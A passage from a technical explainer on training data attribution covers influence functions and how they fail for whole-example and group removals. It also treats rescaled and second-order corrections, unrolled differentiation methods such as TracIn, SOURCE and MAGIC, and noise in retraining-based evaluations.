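Wang, Nguyen and colleagues based λ on the length of training instead. They set it to roughly one divided by the product of the step size and the number of steps in a segment of the training run, since a short run cannot move far along flat directions. Their values ranged from 0.0009 for one of the regression tasks to 0.10 for a network trained on noisy labels for only three epochs, so a single default value is unlikely to suit every network.

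### Replacing the inverse with sampling

The method in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* avoids inverting the curvature. It takes many small steps around the trained parameters, each combining a move down the training loss, a pull back towards the starting point and random noise. At each sampled position, it records the losses on the training and test examples. A training example's influence score is the covariance between its loss and the test example's loss, so the score is positive when the two losses tend to rise and fall together.

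This works because the sampled parameters vary more in flat directions than in steep ones. If the training loss is quadratic, their covariance matrix is exactly the inverse of the damped Hessian, divided by n. If the losses on individual examples are also close to linear over the sampled region, the covariance of two losses is the ordinary influence score with damping γ/n, where γ is the strength of the pull. Otherwise, the covariance also includes higher-order effects that the ordinary formula omits.

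The method has its own errors because sampling accurately around a network's parameters is difficult, and according to the paper, the usual convergence guarantees may not hold. There is also no established way to choose γ, so the problem of choosing the damping remains. These difficulties may partly explain why the method did not consistently beat EKFAC in the retraining tests on CIFAR-10.

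## Why removing whole examples or groups differs from a tiny reweighting

Even with an exact inverse Hessian, an influence score estimates the effect of removing a whole example by extrapolating from a derivative, and it ignores that the removal also takes away the example's share of the curvature. In the model fitted to 1, 2 and 6, each example contributed a third of the curvature, so every predicted parameter change was too small by the same factor and the ranking was still correct. When the shares are unequal, the predicted ranking can differ from the true one.

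### A reversed ranking in linear regression

In linear regression, the prediction for features x is xᵀθ and the loss is r²/2, where the residual r is the true value minus the prediction. The Hessian of the summed loss, K = nH, is here the sum of xxᵀ over the training examples. An example's leverage, h = xᵀK⁻¹x, lies between 0 and 1 and is how much the model's prediction for the example changes when the example's true value rises by 1.

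Deleting the example and refitting the model changes its residual from r to exactly r/(1 − h), where h is its leverage. A high-leverage example can therefore have a small residual r only because it pulled the original fit towards itself.

Removing whole examples can reverse the ranking given by a tiny reweighting, even in a linear regression with two features, no intercept and twelve training examples. Suppose ten of the examples have features (1, 0), so they alone determine θ₁. One of these ten, example A, has a true value 1 above their mean. The other two examples determine θ₂. Example B has features (0, 3) and true value 4, and example C has features (0, 1) and true value 0, so the best fit has θ₂ = 1.2. The test example has features (3, 1), and its true value is 1 above the model's prediction.

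| Example removed | Residual | Leverage | Residual after its own removal | Influence score | True change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.00 | 0.12 | 1.92 |

The influence score puts A first, but retraining puts B first. Without B, only C determines θ₂, which drops from 1.2 to 0. The formula predicts a drop of 0.12 because it uses B's small residual and the curvature that B supplied.

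For any test example, the true change in the prediction is the formula's value multiplied by 1/(1 − h), which is 1.11 for A and 10 for B. If all the leverages were equal, the formula would rank these changes correctly, however high the leverages were. The reversal also depends on the test example. The formula correctly ranks A and B by the effect of removing each one on its own residual, predicting a rise of 0.1 for A and 0.36 for B, although B's true rise is 3.6.

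### Why leverage rises with the number of parameters

In a linear regression without regularisation and with linearly independent features, the leverages add up to the number of parameters d, so the average leverage is d/n. With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, the average is 0.01, and the formula is off by about 1% for a typical example. With 5,000 parameters, it is 0.5, and the true effect of a typical removal is twice the predicted one. The leverages can also vary more. At an average of 0.5, one example may have a leverage of 0.2 and another 0.9, which gives correction factors of 1.25 and 10.

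Once a model has as many parameters as examples, it can usually fit every example exactly. Every leverage is then 1 and every residual is 0, so the formula predicts that no removal has any effect. Regularisation lowers the leverages because the penalty also helps constrain the parameters. Zhang and Zhang describe the same problem for very wide networks with little regularisation.

### Updating the curvature with a Newton step

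The missing change in curvature is easy to put back. Suppose that one removes a set of examples T, whose gradients at the trained parameters θ̂ sum to g and whose Hessians sum to K_T. The full training objective has zero gradient at θ̂, so after the removal its gradient is −g and its Hessian is K − K_T. A Newton step jumps to the minimum of the quadratic function with that gradient and Hessian:

predicted change in θ = (K − K_T)⁻¹ g

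The influence function gives K⁻¹g, which differs from the Newton step only in that it doesn't subtract K_T from K. With squared-error loss, the objective is quadratic, so the Newton step gives the retrained parameters exactly. With other convex losses, some error remains because the curvature varies between θ̂ and the new minimum.

For one example in a linear model, K_T is w·xxᵀ, where w is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. It is 1 for squared error and p(1 − p) for logistic regression with predicted probability p. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for inverting a matrix after such a change, gives

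(K − w·xxᵀ)⁻¹x = K⁻¹x / (1 − h), with h = w·xᵀK⁻¹x

So the whole correction for a single example is a division by 1 − h.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) found that, for logistic regression, a single Newton step very closely matched retraining on most of the datasets tested, even when the influence-function estimate was far off. But the Newton step requires a new matrix inverse for each group, so trying thousands of groups takes a lot of computation.

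### Rescaled influence functions

In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) proposed a version of the Newton step that takes less computation. They compute the step for each training example separately, then add the steps for all examples in a group. In linear and logistic regression, this means dividing each example's ordinary influence by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage.

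Computing the leverages takes little extra computation when the inverse of K is already available, because each one then needs a single matrix-vector product. It takes more for a network where researchers otherwise solve only for H⁻¹ times each test gradient, because leverages need one solve per training example instead of one per test example. When a leverage is high, small errors in the inverse can also change the correction greatly. Estimating a leverage of 0.9 as 0.99 would raise the correction from 10 to 100.

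Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the sum of the Newton steps for removing each example alone stays close to one Newton step for removing the whole group. The proof requires convex losses, leverages that stay below 1 by some margin, and little overlap between the gradients and curvatures of different examples. For linear regression on random Gaussian data with n examples and somewhat fewer parameters, d, the two agree well when the group is much smaller than n/√d, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 examples and 2,500 parameters, n/√d is 200. By their calculation, an earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions covers groups of up to about n/d², which here is less than one example. The theorem doesn't bound the gap between a Newton step and retraining.

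The paper tested the method with logistic regression on images, emails and audio clips, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples at a time. In almost every case the rescaled predictions were close to the true effects, while the ordinary predictions were usually too small. The paper shows the improvement in scatter plots but gives no correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how much the rankings improved. The clearest case is a cat-versus-dog task with 2,048 features and 9,600 images, where ordinary influence functions put the groups in the wrong order and rescaling largely corrected it. On film reviews with 512 features, the two methods agreed when there were many more reviews than features, and ordinary influence functions became less accurate as the number of reviews fell. Strong regularisation also made the two methods agree more closely.

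All of these models were logistic regressions on fixed features, most of which came from pretrained networks. Removing an example therefore could not change the features, as it can when the whole network is trained. The closest evidence for whole networks comes from Zhang and Zhang, whose formula for the full effect of a removal agreed well with retraining.

The difference between full removal and a tiny reweighting seems minor when one random example is removed from the deep image classifiers that Bae and colleagues studied, because the linearisation error was close to zero. But that error was averaged over the whole training set, so it could hide a large effect on a few predictions. The difference is more likely to matter for unusual examples and for groups.

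### Groups and duplicates

For a group, the standard practice is to add up the members' influence scores. Duplicates show what can go wrong. Suppose the small regression dataset contains B twice. Each copy then has a leverage of 0.47, and together they supply 95% of the curvature for θ₂. The changes in the prediction for the test example are:

| Removed | Influence function | Rescaled influence function | True change |
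|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| One copy of B | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Both copies of B | −0.07 | −0.13 | −1.26 |

Removing one copy changes little because the other keeps θ₂ close to its original value. Removing both has 20 times the effect of removing one. Rescaling is exact for each single removal but gives only a tenth of the pair's actual effect, because the copies overlap completely and the theorem requires little overlap. The correct factor for m identical copies is 1/(1 − mh), which Koh and colleagues derive for the Newton step in binary classification.

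In this case a leave-one-out test would not reveal any problem. The influence ranking and the retraining effects agree perfectly, since both put A far above either copy of B, but both are a poor guide to the pair's combined effect. This is K and Søgaard's objection to leave-one-out retraining. In *Under the Influence*, a test of influence functions on language models, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) also describe leave-one-out retraining as prone to missing group-level effects, citing *When do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (Patel and colleagues, 2026) and *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu and colleagues, 2024).

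### Good rankings of groups in convex models

Summed influence scores can fail badly, so Koh and colleagues were surprised by how well they ranked groups on real data. They trained regularised logistic regressions on five datasets and built up to 1,700 groups per dataset, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the approximation fail by choosing groups of similar examples, such as clusters, members of one class, or examples that all had a large influence on the same test example. The summed scores were often far from the true effects in size, but their Spearman correlation with the retraining results was between 0.89 and 0.99.

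The predictions were mostly too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. The exception probably arises because a convex loss lies above its tangent, so a straight-line estimate understates rises and overstates falls.

The wide range of group sizes may have raised these correlations, since a group with 25% of the training data usually has both a larger effect and a larger summed score than one with 0.25%. But predicted and actual effects also agreed well for groups that arose naturally. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by 380 crowdworkers, their correlation was 0.77 to 0.86 when each worker's examples were removed.

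Koh and colleagues also showed that agreement can be poor even for convex models. Using 120 synthetic examples in 60 dimensions, they picked the pairs whose predicted parameter changes differed most in direction from the Newton step. They then constructed a test example for which the influence and Newton predictions were nearly uncorrelated and, for some pairs, had opposite signs. They did not explain why agreement is so much better on real data. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that most examples in a typical dataset have similar leverages, so the influence function underestimates every effect by about the same factor. This is consistent with both the underestimation and the good rankings, and the factors may differ in their cat-versus-dog task.

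### Second-order corrections

One can also approximate the Newton step by expanding its inverse as a series:

(K − K_T)⁻¹ = K⁻¹ + K⁻¹K_TK⁻¹ + K⁻¹K_TK⁻¹K_TK⁻¹ + …

The influence function keeps only the first term. The second term multiplies the curvature of each removed example by the gradients of all the others, so it includes interactions within the group. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) derived a correction that keeps roughly the first two terms. The correction also scales up the weights of the remaining examples, and requires one more Hessian-vector product per group.

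In logistic regression on MNIST, the correction raised the Pearson correlation with retraining by more than 55% when half the training set was removed. It made little difference for small random groups, but for groups from a single class it raised the correlation by at least 15% at every size, because similar examples push the parameters in the same direction. Two terms are not enough when a group supplies nearly all the curvature in some direction. For the two copies of B, the series 1 + 0.95 + 0.90 + … adds up to 19, but its first two terms add up to only 1.95.

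The second-order correction helped much less in a neural network. Basu, You and Feizi trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, and both the ordinary and the second-order predictions were too small and had no significant correlation with retraining. The second-order predictions were only marginally better. The correction fixes one approximation, but influence functions also rely on several other assumptions that don't hold for the network.

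*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects the linear approximation of the test loss. It keeps the ordinary predicted parameter change Δ and adds ½ΔᵀH_testΔ to the estimated change in test loss, where H_test is the Hessian of the test loss. This correction splits into one term for each pair of removed examples, and a pair's term is positive when the two removals push the model's test predictions in similar directions.

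They deliberately removed groups of similar examples, then retrained logistic regressions and whole networks from scratch, including fully connected ones and a ResNet-9. The Spearman correlation for summed scores ranged from strong on MNIST to near zero on harder tasks. Adding the new term gave the highest correlation in all six settings, raising it by up to 0.67. The correction by Basu, You and Feizi was unstable in the same tests, probably because it assumes that the trained parameters change smoothly with the example weights, which may not be true in a non-convex model.

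This is the strongest evidence that ignoring interactions hurts group rankings in whole networks. But Heo and colleagues predicted the average loss over a test set. A well-trained model is often near the minimum of that average, where the slope is small and the curvature matters more. The gain may be smaller for a single test example, whose loss usually has a steeper slope. The term also doesn't account for the change in training curvature. For the two copies of B, it would raise the predicted change in test loss from 0.066 to 0.069, but the true change is 2.06.

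### Choosing the most influential subset

Additive scores make it easy to search for the group of a given size with the largest effect, by taking the top-ranked examples. But the result can be far from the best group. If the other nine examples that determine θ₁ are identical, the two top-ranked removals for lowering the test prediction are A and one copy of B. Removing that pair lowers the prediction by 0.40, while removing both copies of B lowers it by 1.26. Exact leave-one-out retraining would give the same wrong pair, so better influence scores for single examples would not help.

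Basu, You and Feizi search for the whole group at once by optimising their second-order score. On synthetic data, this found groups with a larger estimated influence than groups taken from the top of the ordinary ranking, especially when the groups were large. They appear to have compared the groups using their own estimates, not retraining.

Heo and colleagues retrained networks, but for the related problem of choosing which examples to train on. The top-ranked images from a pool of 5,000 came from only a few classes when the selection was small, and networks trained on them did worse than networks trained on random images. Adding the pairwise term, which penalises candidates that resemble earlier choices, gave better results than random selection.

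The same happened with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. The average score over seven tasks was 57.3 with additive influence scores, 63.0 with random selection and 66.9 with the pairwise term.

### When larger groups help or hurt the agreement

Removing a larger group moves the model further from the point where the influence formula computes its derivatives. In convex models, where retraining gives a definite answer, this makes the predicted effect sizes less accurate, and the problem appears at smaller group sizes when the examples are similar than when they are random. Bae and colleagues also found that linearisation error rose sharply with the share of data removed. In deep networks, however, a larger group's effect is easier to distinguish from run-to-run noise. Measured agreement should therefore improve with group size while noise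 is the main problem, then worsen once interactions and changes in curvature become the larger source of error. None of the group experiments described here locates that turning point for a deep network.

Influence functions can make large errors in the size of effects and still rank groups well if the groups are all random and equally large. When each group is a random half of the data, as in the LDS, it often supplies about half the curvature in directions that many examples share. The Newton step's predictions are then all roughly double those of the influence function, which leaves the Spearman correlation unchanged. This doesn't hold in directions that depend on only a few examples, because one random half may contain all of them and another none. A network with many more parameters than training examples is likely to have many such directions.

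## How a small data change grows during training

The Newton step and the other corrections for removing whole examples still start from the trained model and estimate in a single step where retraining should end. Retraining repeats every training step with slightly different data, and each step starts from parameters that the earlier steps have changed. The influence formula uses only the gradients and curvature at the final parameters, so it contains no information about those steps. An effect that is tiny after the first step may die out or grow before training ends.

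### Following one parameter through training

Suppose a model has one parameter θ and trains by gradient descent with step size η. One training example, whose gradient is a constant g, gets a small extra weight ε. If R′ is the slope of the training loss, each step is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η[R′(θ(t)) + εg]

Let J(t) be the derivative of θ(t) with respect to ε. J(0) is zero, because the initial parameter doesn't depend on the data. If the training loss has a constant curvature h, differentiating the step gives

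J(t+1) = (1 − ηh) J(t) − ηg

The last term is the change the example contributes at this step. The factor 1 − ηh scales the change carried over from earlier steps.

If h is positive and the step size is small enough, J settles at −g/h, the value that the recursion leaves unchanged. This is the influence function for a model with one parameter, so the standard formula is correct after enough training. If h is −1 and η is 0.1, the factor is 1.1, so any change grows by 10% per step, or about 13,800-fold in 100 steps.

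The table shows J after 100 steps with η = 0.1 and g = −1, next to three approximations.

| Curvature h | True value | Influence function | Influence function, damping 0.1 | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 6.34 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.52 | 100.00 | 9.09 | 10 |
| −1 | 13,780 | −1.00 | −1.11 | 10 |

In the nearly flat direction (h = 0.01), the influence function is about ten times too large because 100 steps are far too few for the effect to build up fully. Damping corrects most of that error. With negative curvature, the influence function has the wrong sign, and damping doesn't help.

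Computing J by working through the training steps is called unrolled differentiation. In a network, J(t) is a vector and a Hessian replaces h. That Hessian changes from step to step, so a direction can have negative curvature early in training and positive curvature at the end. The final Hessian then does not show that the effect of a data change once grew in that direction.

### What TracIn leaves out

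TracIn seems to avoid this problem because it adds up gradient products from several points in training, each weighted by the step size. Schioppa and colleagues showed that this sum is incomplete. Their Theorem 2 gives the full derivative after T steps of stochastic gradient descent:

J(T) = − Σ ηₜgₜ − Σ ηₜHₜJ(t)

Here gₜ is the training example's gradient at step t and Hₜ is the Hessian of that step's loss. TracIn keeps only the first sum. The second sum describes how changes from earlier steps alter later gradients, and it produces the factor 1 − ηh in the one-parameter model. Without the second sum, J grows by the same amount at every step regardless of curvature, which is why TracIn gives 10 in every row of the table.

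The omission also means that TracIn's result doesn't depend on the order of the steps, because a sum is the same in any order. If an example's weight changes at only one step, TracIn includes a term for that step but leaves out its effect on later steps. Schioppa and colleagues tested this by retraining the language model BERT with stochastic gradient descent. They found that TracIn predicted the parameter change less accurately than the full formula, except when the change in weight was extremely small.

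### How far two training runs can drift apart

Even the full derivative is useful only if the change it predicts stays small enough for a first-order approximation. Theorem 3 in the same paper limits how far apart two runs can end up if they start from the same parameters and use the same batches, but one of them gives some data an extra weight ε:

distance between final parameters ≤ CεS(1 + e^(2AS))

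S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. C limits how much the extra weight changes the gradient, and A limits how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters move. With A = 10, increasing S from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the bound from about 0.84Cε to about 11,000Cε. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence methods can predict the parameters for only a limited number of steps, and that testing them by retraining from scratch is a mistake.

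The theorem alone does not establish this, because it gives only an upper bound. The bound depends on the size of the curvature but not its sign, so it allows exponential growth even in a convex model. In a one-parameter model with a curvature of 10, the two runs stay within 0.1Cε of each other if the steps are small, but the bound at S = 0.5 is 11,000Cε.

Schioppa and colleagues therefore measured the distance in BERT, fine-tuned to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative (the SST-2 dataset), and in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. From an intermediate checkpoint, they continued training with and without extra weight on 16 training examples, keeping the batches and all other random choices the same. In both networks, the distance between the two runs grew exponentially with the learning rate summed over steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. In BERT's slower phase, the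 exponent was between 30 and 130 times this sum. At the model's training rate of 0.00001, another 1,000 steps would multiply the distance by 1.3 to 3.7.

A first-order prediction fails when the curvature changes as the parameters move. When the curvature is constant, θ(t) is a linear function of ε, so ε times J(t) predicts the parameter change exactly at every step, even after exponential growth by a factor of 13,800.

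The loss −½θ² + ¼θ⁴ has a local maximum at 0 and minima at −1 and 1. Training starts at 0 with η = 0.1 and g = −1. With an extra weight of 0.001, the predicted and true values of θ after 30 steps are both 0.016. After 100 steps the prediction is 13.8, but θ has settled near 1. With an extra weight of 0.00001, the prediction after 100 steps is still good, at 0.138 against a true value of 0.137. The more training amplifies a data change, the smaller that change must be for the derivative to predict its effect accurately.

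The exponents that Schioppa and colleagues measured suggest that their runs had left this range. If the distance were proportional to ε, every value of ε would give the same exponent, but the exponent for BERT depended on ε.

### How predictions faded

The most direct evidence comes from the experiment that also showed conjugate gradient failing. Schioppa and colleagues continued training while subtracting a hundredth of one example's loss at every step. They computed the influence scores once, at the starting checkpoint, for 32 training examples and 16 test examples. They repeated this 25 times for BERT and nine times for the ResNet, with new examples each time.

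For BERT, the correlation between the scores and the changes in test loss started high but fell quickly to around zero. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and took longer to fade. Starting from a later checkpoint gave the same pattern for BERT, and using three checkpoints for TracIn did not improve the result. The correlation also faded for T5, another language model, and for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. The vision transformer's correlation first reached a high peak, so the dataset alone can't explain the ResNet's low one. Influence faded more slowly when BERT was fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent instead of the Adam optimiser.

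For scores that include the inverse Hessian, the correlation fell with more training, whereas in a convex model it should rise. The first step in a convex model moves the parameters along the example's gradient, and only further training brings the change closer to the influence function's prediction.

The experiment has two limitations. The scores came from the starting checkpoint, so the decline does not show how well the full derivative J(t) would have predicted the same changes. The change in the data was also much larger than an ordinary deletion. Deleting one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images reduces its weight by 0.00002. If the batch loss is an average, as is usual, subtracting a hundredth of one image's loss at every step is a change 500 times as large. A first-order approximation could hold for much longer after an ordinary deletion.

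### Why the linearisation error could still be small

Bae, Ng and colleagues found earlier that linearisation error was close to zero for single deletions in image classifiers. They measured that error on the PBRF, which keeps the parameters close to the trained model and does not repeat the original training, so their finding does not necessarily conflict with this result.

Under the PBRF, the parameters move by only |g|/(nλ) in a direction that doesn't affect the training predictions. With n = 50,000 examples, λ = 0.001 and a gradient of size |g| = 1, that distance is 0.02. A linear approximation can easily be accurate over such a short distance, even if it would be inaccurate over thousands of ordinary training steps.

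Their cold-start retraining did repeat those steps, with the same initial parameters and batch order as the original run. Any growth in a deletion's effect would therefore have appeared in the warm-start gap, which was often the largest of the five differences. The two sets of results are compatible, since a deletion can have a nearly linear effect on the PBRF and still lead a full training run to a different solution. Schioppa and colleagues also see no conflict for convex losses, where they attribute the linearisation error to their parameter divergence.

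### Correcting predictions in a few steps

Even if influence scores are accurate for only a few steps, they may still be useful for tasks that take no longer than that. Schioppa and colleagues tested this on wrong predictions. For each one, they used influence scores to find the 50 training examples that most supported the prediction, relabelled them with the test example's correct answer, and fine-tuned the model on them for up to 50 steps. They also tried fine-tuning on the 50 examples that most opposed the prediction, with their labels unchanged. As a baseline, they relabelled randomly chosen training examples from the wrongly predicted class.

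Both methods corrected far more of BERT's errors than the baseline did. On CIFAR-10, relabelling the supporting examples raised the success rate by only 2% on average and cut the number of steps by 6%. Training on the opposing examples didn't work there because only 54% of them belonged to the correct class.

Most labels in these datasets were already correct, so relabelling usually introduced errors. A smaller test used Wikipedia discussion comments labelled as toxic or not, many of them wrongly. Schioppa and colleagues collected 14 misclassified comments for which a highly ranked supporting example was itself mislabelled. Correcting that example and training on it fixed the prediction in 3.0 steps on average, compared with 5.1 when they shuffled the supporting examples among the test comments. It also left 98.1% of the model's other predictions unchanged, compared with 96.3% after shuffling.

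These results show that high-scoring examples are efficient to fine-tune on, but not that they caused the original errors or that the model would have been right if it had never trained on them. Testing those claims requires a method that follows the whole training run.

### SOURCE: training in segments

Exact unrolled differentiation normally requires the parameters from every step, which take up too much memory for a large network. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, report that the largest model to which anyone had applied it, as far as they knew, had 300,000 parameters. Their own method, SOURCE, approximates the calculation from a few saved checkpoints:

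1. Divide the training run into segments. Most of the experiments used six checkpoints and three segments, for the early, middle and late parts of training.
2. Within each segment, average the Hessian and the training example's gradient over the checkpoints, and treat both averages as constant.
3. Calculate how much effect the example builds up in each segment and how much of that effect remains after the later segments.
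4. Add up what remains from all the segments and multiply it by the test gradient.

Over K steps of size η, the effect in a direction with curvature h builds up to the average gradient times (1 − e^(−ηKh))/(nh). Each later segment of K steps multiplies that effect by e^(−ηKh). If ηK is 10, one later segment leaves almost none of the effect in a direction with curvature 1, but 99% of it where the curvature is 0.001. The effect of early data therefore survives later training mainly in directions with low curvature.

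The build-up formula behaves much like 1/(h + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), the damping used in the one-parameter table. An ordinary damped influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment, except that it uses the final gradients and curvature instead of averages.

SOURCE does not capture the exponential growth that Schioppa and colleagues describe. To keep the calculation practical and stable, it uses EKFAC's approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues. The multiplier e^(−ηKh) therefore never exceeds 1, so an effect can shrink or persist from one segment to the next but cannot grow. SOURCE does account for unfinished training, the learning-rate schedule and when in training the model used each example.

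With six checkpoints, SOURCE needs about six times as much computation as influence functions with EKFAC. Averaging the parameters within each segment reduces this to three times. Bae, Lin and colleagues compared SOURCE with influence functions, TRAK, TracIn and a method based on the similarity of internal representations, on tasks including regression, image and text classification, and language modelling. SOURCE had the highest LDS when they used one trained model. When they averaged scores over ten models, it still had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9. Correlations dropped sharply for all the methods when they removed single examples.

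SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the assumptions behind influence functions fail most obviously. In two experiments, Bae, Lin and colleagues corrupted part of the training data and stopped training after three epochs. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, which they had beaten in the earlier experiments. In two others, the researchers trained a network on one dataset and then on another, and tried to predict the effect of removing data from the first stage. Influence functions cannot separate the stages, so the researchers had to pool the two datasets to compute them. SOURCE treated each stage as a segment. Across these four experiments, its scores from a single model typically beat the other methods' scores averaged over ten models.

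They also compared SOURCE on FashionMNIST with Hydra, a method that follows training but sets the Hessian to zero, and concluded that an accurate Hessian is important for good attribution. This supports the claim that the term missing from TracIn matters. SOURCE's own curvature estimate could also be improved, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues designed ASTRA to work with SOURCE as well as with influence functions.

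### MAGIC: differentiating through every step

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, computed the full derivative without SOURCE's approximations. They fixed the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that the weights on the training examples completely determine the trained model. They then differentiated the test loss with respect to those weights, using an algorithm called REPLAY from Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. It works backwards:

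1. Train the model and compute the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters.
2. Go back one training step and calculate how the weight of each example in that step's batch affected the test loss through the step.
3. Carry the gradient back through the step, which gives the gradient with respect to the parameters before it.
4. Repeat until the start of training, then add up each example's contributions.

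The recursion for J would need a separate calculation for every training example. Working backwards gives the derivatives for all training examples at once, but only for one test example.

Storing every intermediate result would take terabytes even for a small network trained on MNIST. REPLAY instead saves a few states and reruns parts of training to recover the others, which is possible because training is deterministic. For 1,000 steps, it could need about 30 saved states and the equivalent of four training runs. In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom put the compute at three to five training runs per test example. For a single test example on CIFAR-10, MAGIC was faster than TRAK or influence functions with EKFAC. For 1,000 test examples, it would take the equivalent of 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, whereas the compute needed by the other two methods hardly rises.

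When Ilyas and Engstrom trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with random 1% subsets of the training data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes in test loss, while the scores from EKFAC and TRAK had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy declined as they removed more data, up to 20%, as expected of a linear approximation.

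Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with 500 test examples and 300 retrained models for each removal size. They also developed a method, SPELL, to reduce the computation. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can compute the derivative of any weighted combination of test losses. SPELL does this for a limited number of combinations and uses the results to estimate the scores for each test example. The table gives the LDS for the ResNet-9, averaged over ten random seeds, and for a language model of 92 million parameters fine-tuned on short stories, averaged over four.

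| Backward passes for 500 test examples | ResNet-9, 1% removed | ResNet-9, 5% removed | Language model, 1% removed | Language model, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The exact derivative again predicted retraining very well, but the LDS fell by roughly half when the researchers used a fifth as many backward passes. SPELL also needs one extra forward calculation per backward pass. All three papers share an author, so the second set of results is not an independent replication.

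Ignoring the training run explains only part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.96. EKFAC also inverts the curvature inaccurately, especially for a convolutional network like the ResNet-9, and this test can't separate the two errors. Unlike in most LDS tests, Ilyas and Engstrom tried to predict how one particular run would have gone with different data, so they retrained with the same random choices. EKFAC and TRAK estimate the average effect over many runs, and even a perfect estimate of that average could miss changes specific to one run.

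### Smooth training and the limits of fading

MAGIC's influence predictions are accurate over complete training runs, despite the claim that such predictions work for only a few steps. But this accuracy depends on training procedures that Ilyas and Engstrom call smooth, in which small changes to the data weights don't change the derivative abruptly. With standard procedures, Engstrom and colleagues found that derivatives through training were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimisation.

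They measure smoothness by training three times, changing the data weights by the same small amount between runs. If training is smooth, the model's output changes by about the same amount from the first run to the second as from the second to the third. In the hilltop example, extra weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.002 give final parameters of 0, about 1 and about 1. The first weight change moves the parameter into the valley and the second hardly moves it, so training is far from smooth. Even the exact derivative at zero weight predicts neither result.

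Making training smooth can require changing the network or the optimiser. For the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside a square root in the Adam optimiser to stop the derivatives from becoming enormous. In their ResNet-9, they replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each region of an image, with a smooth alternative. They also found that a few hundred steps of preliminary training were enough to make the rest of the run smooth, but the derivative then leaves out the effects of data used during those steps. The language model in the table likewise started from a pretrained model, and its scores cover only the fine-tuning data.

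MAGIC therefore shows that first-order predictions need not fade in every deep network, although there is still evidence that they often do. Schioppa and colleagues used ordinary training procedures and scores from a single checkpoint, or a few checkpoints for TracIn, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom used smooth training and the derivative of the whole run. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that when training is not smooth, no method that adds up scores for individual examples can predict the results well.

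The changes to the data also differed. Leaving out 1% of CIFAR-10 removes the weight of 500 images, the same total weight that Schioppa and colleagues subtracted from one image. But the gradients of 500 random images point in different directions and largely cancel. If they are roughly independent, their sum is about 22 times smaller than the sum of 500 identical gradients, which makes it much easier to stay within the range where a linear approximation is accurate.

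Smooth training alone is not enough to make influence functions accurate. Ilyas and Engstrom tested EKFAC and TRAK on the same smoothly trained networks as MAGIC, and the LDS for both stayed below 0.4.

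## Random variation between retraining runs

Most retraining tests randomize the initial parameters, the order of the data or both, so two runs on identical data give different models, with different losses on the same test example. When researchers remove a training example, retrain once and record the change in test loss, they measure the effect of the removal plus noise. This noise lowers the correlation between influence scores and the measured changes, even if the scores predict the effect of removal perfectly. Ilyas and Engstrom eliminated almost all of it by fixing every random choice in training.

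### The noise ceiling

Let s be the true effect of a removal, meaning the change in test loss averaged over all possible training runs, and let e be the noise in one retraining. The measured effect is s + e. Averaging R independent retrainings leaves s unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by R. If the noise is unrelated to the true effects, the covariance between the true and measured effects is simply the variance of s. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation for perfect scores:

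highest correlation = √( σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₑ²/R) )

Here σₛ is the standard deviation of the true effects across the removals, and σₑ is the standard deviation of the noise in one retraining. Vary and colleagues use the same formula to compute their LDS ceilings for ResNet-9, and trace it to a 1904 paper by Charles Spearman.

The table shows the ceiling when the standard deviation is 0.01 for true effects and 0.05 for noise. These values are illustrative, not measured.

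| Examples removed together | Retrainings per removal | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 107 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.89 |

Removing 100 examples together raises the ceiling on the correlation as much as retraining 100 times for each example removed alone. The sum of 100 independent effects has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the noise stays at 0.05.

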